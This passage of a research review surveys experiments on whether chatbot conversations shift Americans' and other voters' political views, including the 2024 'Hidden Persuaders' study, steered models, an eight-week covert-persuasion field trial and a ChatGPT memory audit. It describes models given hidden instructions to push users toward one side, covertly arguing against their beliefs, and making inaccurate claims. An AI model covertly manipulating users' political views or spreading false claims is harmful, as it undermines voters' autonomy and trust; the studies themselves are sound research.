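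Survey experiments on advertising are a closer match because they can also measure vote choice immediately. Luke Hewitt and others analysed an archive of tests that campaigns had run on their own advertisements, and Aldahoul and colleagues give the average effects. "Down-ballot" races are those for offices below the presidency.

| What people saw or did | Outcome | Effect, points |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, 2018 down-ballot races | Vote choice | 2.3 |
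| Advertisement, 2020 down-ballot races | Vote choice | 1.2 |
| Advertisement, 2020 presidential race | Vote choice | 0.8 |
| Conversation with a model, 2024 | Share preferring Biden, before and after | 2.3 |
| Conversation with a model, 2024 | Biden-leaning percentage, control-adjusted | about 1.9 |

The table uses the share of participants who preferred Biden, which rose from 45.6% to 47.9%, because the 3.9-point change in the vote margin also includes Trump's losses. On either measure, the conversation had two to three times the effect of an average advertisement in the 2020 presidential race, and about the same effect as one in the 2018 down-ballot races. The estimate is considerably uncertain, with a control-adjusted interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.0 points for the three models combined, so an effect as small as 0.8 points is just about possible.

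A conversation also takes more of a voter's time and attention than an advertisement does, so five exchanges about the candidates would probably have more effect than a short video. "Hidden Persuaders" acknowledges in a footnote that differences in outcomes and statistical methods make direct comparison difficult.

### From survey answers to votes

Potter and colleagues argue that the shift is politically meaningful because presidential elections are often close. Its effect on an election would depend on how many voters have such conversations and how much of the shift lasts. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, and the entire 3.9-point shift lasted until election day, the national margin would move by about 0.4 points. That could decide a very close election, but both assumptions are generous.

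Referees raised similar doubts about *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an experiment that David Rand and others ran later in the same campaign. One warned that basing a claim about election outcomes on a shift of two or three points on a 100-point scale "could be an overreach", particularly in a national race full of competing messages. Another pointed out that a person can easily move from 100 points to 98, and asked how many had actually crossed the midpoint. Potter and Song's team did count this, and found that five people crossed from Trump to Biden and nobody crossed the other way.

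The experiment had no follow-up, so it can't show whether even those five still preferred Biden a week later. In the ICLR Blogposts essay, Potter and her co-authors acknowledge that the shifts might fade or never become votes, and they call for field experiments. The revised paper adds that ethical problems could make such experiments difficult. The essay cites work by Thomas Costello and others as a reason to think the effect might last. They found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months, but they had told the model to change people's minds.

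The researchers also suggest that their result could be a lower bound, since many participants wanted to talk for longer. But the Trump supporters who came away disliking AI could avoid political conversations with it in ordinary life. Longer conversations might also repeat arguments that had already had their effect.

The sample also adds some uncertainty. Everyone in it had signed up to an online research platform and passed a writing test, so it probably included few people who dislike typing out their views. Quotas for party and gender don't correct for that.

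The last sessions took place six days before the televised debate of 27 June, and Biden left the race less than a month after the debate. The result may not hold for other candidates. Potter and colleagues suggest that models might have less influence when they have little information about a politician. The advertising results give reason to expect the opposite, since effects were larger in races where voters tend to know less about the candidates.

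### How the revised version changed the claims

The abstract of the proceedings version begins its voter results with the finding that "about 20%" of Trump supporters reduced their support for him. That figure counts any reduction and leaves out Trump supporters who moved the other way. The revised abstract instead reports that the vote margin widened from 0.7% to 4.6%, which the earlier version reported only in the body. The margin counts movement in both directions, but it sounds more like an election result and was measured without a control group.

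Many of the other revisions make the wording more cautious. The researchers first described the conversations as a more "realistic" scenario, but now call them more "spontaneous". They also changed "unintended LLM persuasion" to "unintended LLM influence". In the abstract, they now say that the cause of the shift needs further study.

The limitations section also grew. The proceedings version covered sample size and observer bias. The revision adds self-reporting bias, the experiment's timing, the fading of persuasion, the reliance on one prompt and the focus on two particular candidates.

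The comparison with campaigns became stronger, though. The first abstract called the result "noteworthy" given the minimal effects found in many campaign studies. The revised abstract says the effect is larger than in many previous studies, and leaves the warning about this comparison in a footnote.

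## Later experiments on whether chatbots move voters

Potter and colleagues argued that models can sway voters without being instructed to, and that this could happen in routine conversations. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument separately, more often on policy issues than on candidates.

### Unsteered models and policy issues

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, in its August 2026 version, reports the experiment that comes closest to testing ordinary, unsteered models. Aldahoul and colleagues recruited 1,523 Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked them about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, with one policy proposal for each issue. In most cases, participants discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes and then chose "Support" or "Oppose".

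The researchers measured the models' political leanings and, for each issue, picked those that gave the most conservative and most liberal answers. They gave some models a hidden instruction to argue for their side, and told the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For comparison, some participants talked to a model that presented both sides, and some answered without a conversation. Each participant could be placed in a different group for each issue.

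All three models in the 2024 experiment favoured Biden, whereas these models leaned in both directions. If leaning matters, people who talk to a conservative-leaning model should end up more conservative on that issue than people who talk to a liberal-leaning one. The researchers compared the two groups' odds of taking the conservative side using an odds ratio, which equals 1 if the model's leaning makes no difference. For unsteered models it was 0.98, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 1.17. Steering made the effect 10.6 percentage points larger and worked in both directions, though more strongly for conservative arguments. The abstract gives an average effect of 3.5 points across all the models, which is due to the steered conversations.

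The null result is fairly precise. The interval's upper limit is an odds ratio of 1.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which is below the 2.3-point rise in the share of participants preferring Biden in the 2024 study. Before the experiment, the researchers had set the smallest effect worth detecting at an odds ratio of about 1.56, which is roughly 4 points if it converts at the same rate as their other results. Ruling out only an effect that large would not have counted against the 2024 finding, which was smaller. Participants wrote nothing in 391 of the assigned conversations, which could have hidden an effect, but the odds ratio without those cases is still only 1.02.

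An earlier version of the paper reported that models influenced people even in information-seeking conversations. For the new version, Aldahoul and colleagues used only data collected after a fixed date, to exclude any data they had seen while designing the study. Under this stricter test, they no longer found that unsteered models influenced people.

This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 finding. Aldahoul and colleagues measured positions on policy, and a person can think better of Biden without changing their mind about taxes. Their unsteered models also didn't have to give opinions, whereas the 2024 prompt required one in every reply. Half of the unsteered conversations ended on the side the model was supposed to favour, which is about what we would expect by chance. The leaning may have barely shown in three minutes, or it may have shown and had no effect. Either way, the result counts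 against extending the 2024 finding to everyday questions about policy.

Aldahoul and colleagues found that people shifted less when a model argued against their own party, whereas in the 2024 study most of the shift came from Trump supporters. They had predicted no difference, and their pilot had pointed in the opposite direction, so they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Models that argue for one side

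In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared conversations with models that leaned in different directions, which the 2024 experiment had not done. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout and added hidden text to each message to make the model liberal, conservative or neutral. The 299 participants, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, didn't know which version they were talking to.

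In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the model about them. Conservatives tend to support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and liberals tend to support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model lowered both parties' support for the conservative topics, and the conservative model raised Democrats' support for them. The conservative model also lowered both parties' support for the liberal topics.

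In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and showed the model their plan. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

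Everyone in the study talked to a model, so conversation alone can't explain these differences. This is good evidence that a model's slant can determine which way people's views shift. But the slants were strong and deliberate, most participants had little reason to hold firm views on the Lacey Act, and each combination of party and model included only about 50 people.

On the liberal topics, the neutral model moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction, even though it declined to take a position on 76% of the items in a political questionnaire. The liberal model had no further effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that party members lack settled positions on such little-known issues. A plain description may have made the policies sound attractive, which would fit the suggestion that participants in 2024 moved because they learned something.

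Participants asked for the model's opinion more often in the budget task than in the topic task. In about 81% of cases, they began the topic task by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. In the budget task, 48% asked for its opinion. A prompt that makes a model volunteer opinions is therefore unrealistic for someone looking up a policy, but less so for someone who wants help with a decision.

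In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot's effect on candidate choice in the same presidential race, after Harris had replaced Biden. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Harris or Trump. As in the Hidden Persuaders study, the model received each person's reasons for their preference and could tailor its arguments to them, but this time participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

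The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The pro-Trump model moved Harris supporters less, by a little over two points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Each model moved people towards its own candidate, so the direction of the shift came from the models' instructions and not from a general tendency to drift left after talking to an AI.

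Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump model. The rise for Harris is close to the 2.3-point rise for Biden in the earlier experiment, even though Potter and colleagues had not told their models to favour anyone. The comparison is rough, because the candidates and the length of the conversations differed, but it suggests that models with a political leaning that are told to share their opinions can affect voters much as models told to favour a candidate do.

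The models also raised the stated likelihood of voting among people who already supported the candidate the model argued for, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 for Harris supporters. This effect would not show up in a vote margin like the one in the 2024 paper, which counts only preferences.

When the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effects were larger. The table compares people who talked to a model arguing for the named candidate with people who talked to one arguing for the main opponent.

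| Election | Candidate | Difference in share who would vote for the candidate, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

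A few minutes of argument had less effect in the US presidential race, possibly because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade. When the team tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached at least 10 points on the 100-point scale.

Lin and colleagues also contacted American participants again, which Potter and colleagues had not done. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month. If the 2024 effect faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk from 1.9 points to about 0.6. A separate experiment on immigration policy suggests a similar rate. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report that conversations with a steered model raised support for letting illegal immigrants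 pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points at first, and that about 5 points remained roughly a month later.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

In the Canadian experiment, researchers told some models to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5 but made no significant difference for Carney. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied the role of information in a much larger sample of nearly 77,000 participants. The models that put the most information in their replies were the most persuasive, but they also made the most errors. David Rand, who worked on both projects, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". His point was that a model that keeps making claims will eventually make some false ones.

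Lin and colleagues found errors too, although they had told their models to stick to facts. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

These results make it more plausible that information from the models caused the 2024 shift, but political leaning could still have played a part, since it can also affect which facts a model presents.

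### Eight weeks of covert argument

Aldahoul and colleagues cautioned that their null result for a single conversation might not rule out an effect from repeated chatbot use, since even tiny effects might build up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this possibility in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

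The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups over eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert argument and by 21 points after the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through a political argument.

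The covert chatbot was steered to oppose whatever each user already believed. This is stronger pressure than a model's default leaning exerts, so the small effect is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary use produces large shifts. The effect also depended on how often users raised the subject, and someone who mostly wanted recipes and help with spreadsheets would rarely have seen the chatbot's argument. The result therefore doesn't show that models are bad at covert persuasion.

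Velez and colleagues' chatbot pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions, so its effects would largely cancel out across the population. A default leaning shared by the most popular assistants could matter more in an election because it would push everyone the same way. The experiment concerned an economic policy, though, and preferences between two famous candidates may be harder to move.

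### Ordinary use before the 2026 midterms

Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8%, in a Pew survey, to 40%, in a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, depending on how the question was worded. Both figures appear in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research group at Princeton University.

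The group studied how ChatGPT answers people in their own accounts, where it can draw on earlier conversations. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about where candidates stood, and others were direct requests for advice on whom to vote for, given an issue the person cared about. Two language models, which were not told whether memory was on, then rated each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans).

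Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation, both with memory on. The replies in the 2024 experiment were much more opinionated. In one published example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democrat.

Such cases were exceptions. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mainly by changing what they emphasised. The results are preliminary, and a judge model from the same company may not detect every slant. The audit also didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

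If the pattern holds, the 2024 result is harder to apply to current assistants. A memory that nudges answers towards the user's party would soften the pro-Democratic slant for Trump supporters, who accounted for most of the 2024 shift. It would be more likely to reinforce what users already think than to change it.

A campaign that built its own chatbot could remove these restraints, but it would have to get voters to talk to it. Chen and colleagues tested how hard that is by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing them to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, on the researchers' assumptions, 57,000 votes.

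They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, compared with $100 by conventional advertising. This comparison strongly favors chatbots because it assumes that a chatbot keeps its full experimental effect in real life, while an advertisement keeps only 1%, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. Using the median expert's figure of 14%, persuading a voter by advertisement would cost about $7.

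Models have become more persuasive since then. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas the 2025 study had found the two about equal. However, chatbots can only persuade voters who engage with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a CBS News report in which one midterm campaign said that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted had replied to its chatbot's text messages.

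Tadepalli also argues that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms and still did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The low response rates are more informative, but they apply to chatbots that campaigns have to promote. ChatGPT and its competitors already have users, and 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which appear without anyone asking a chatbot.
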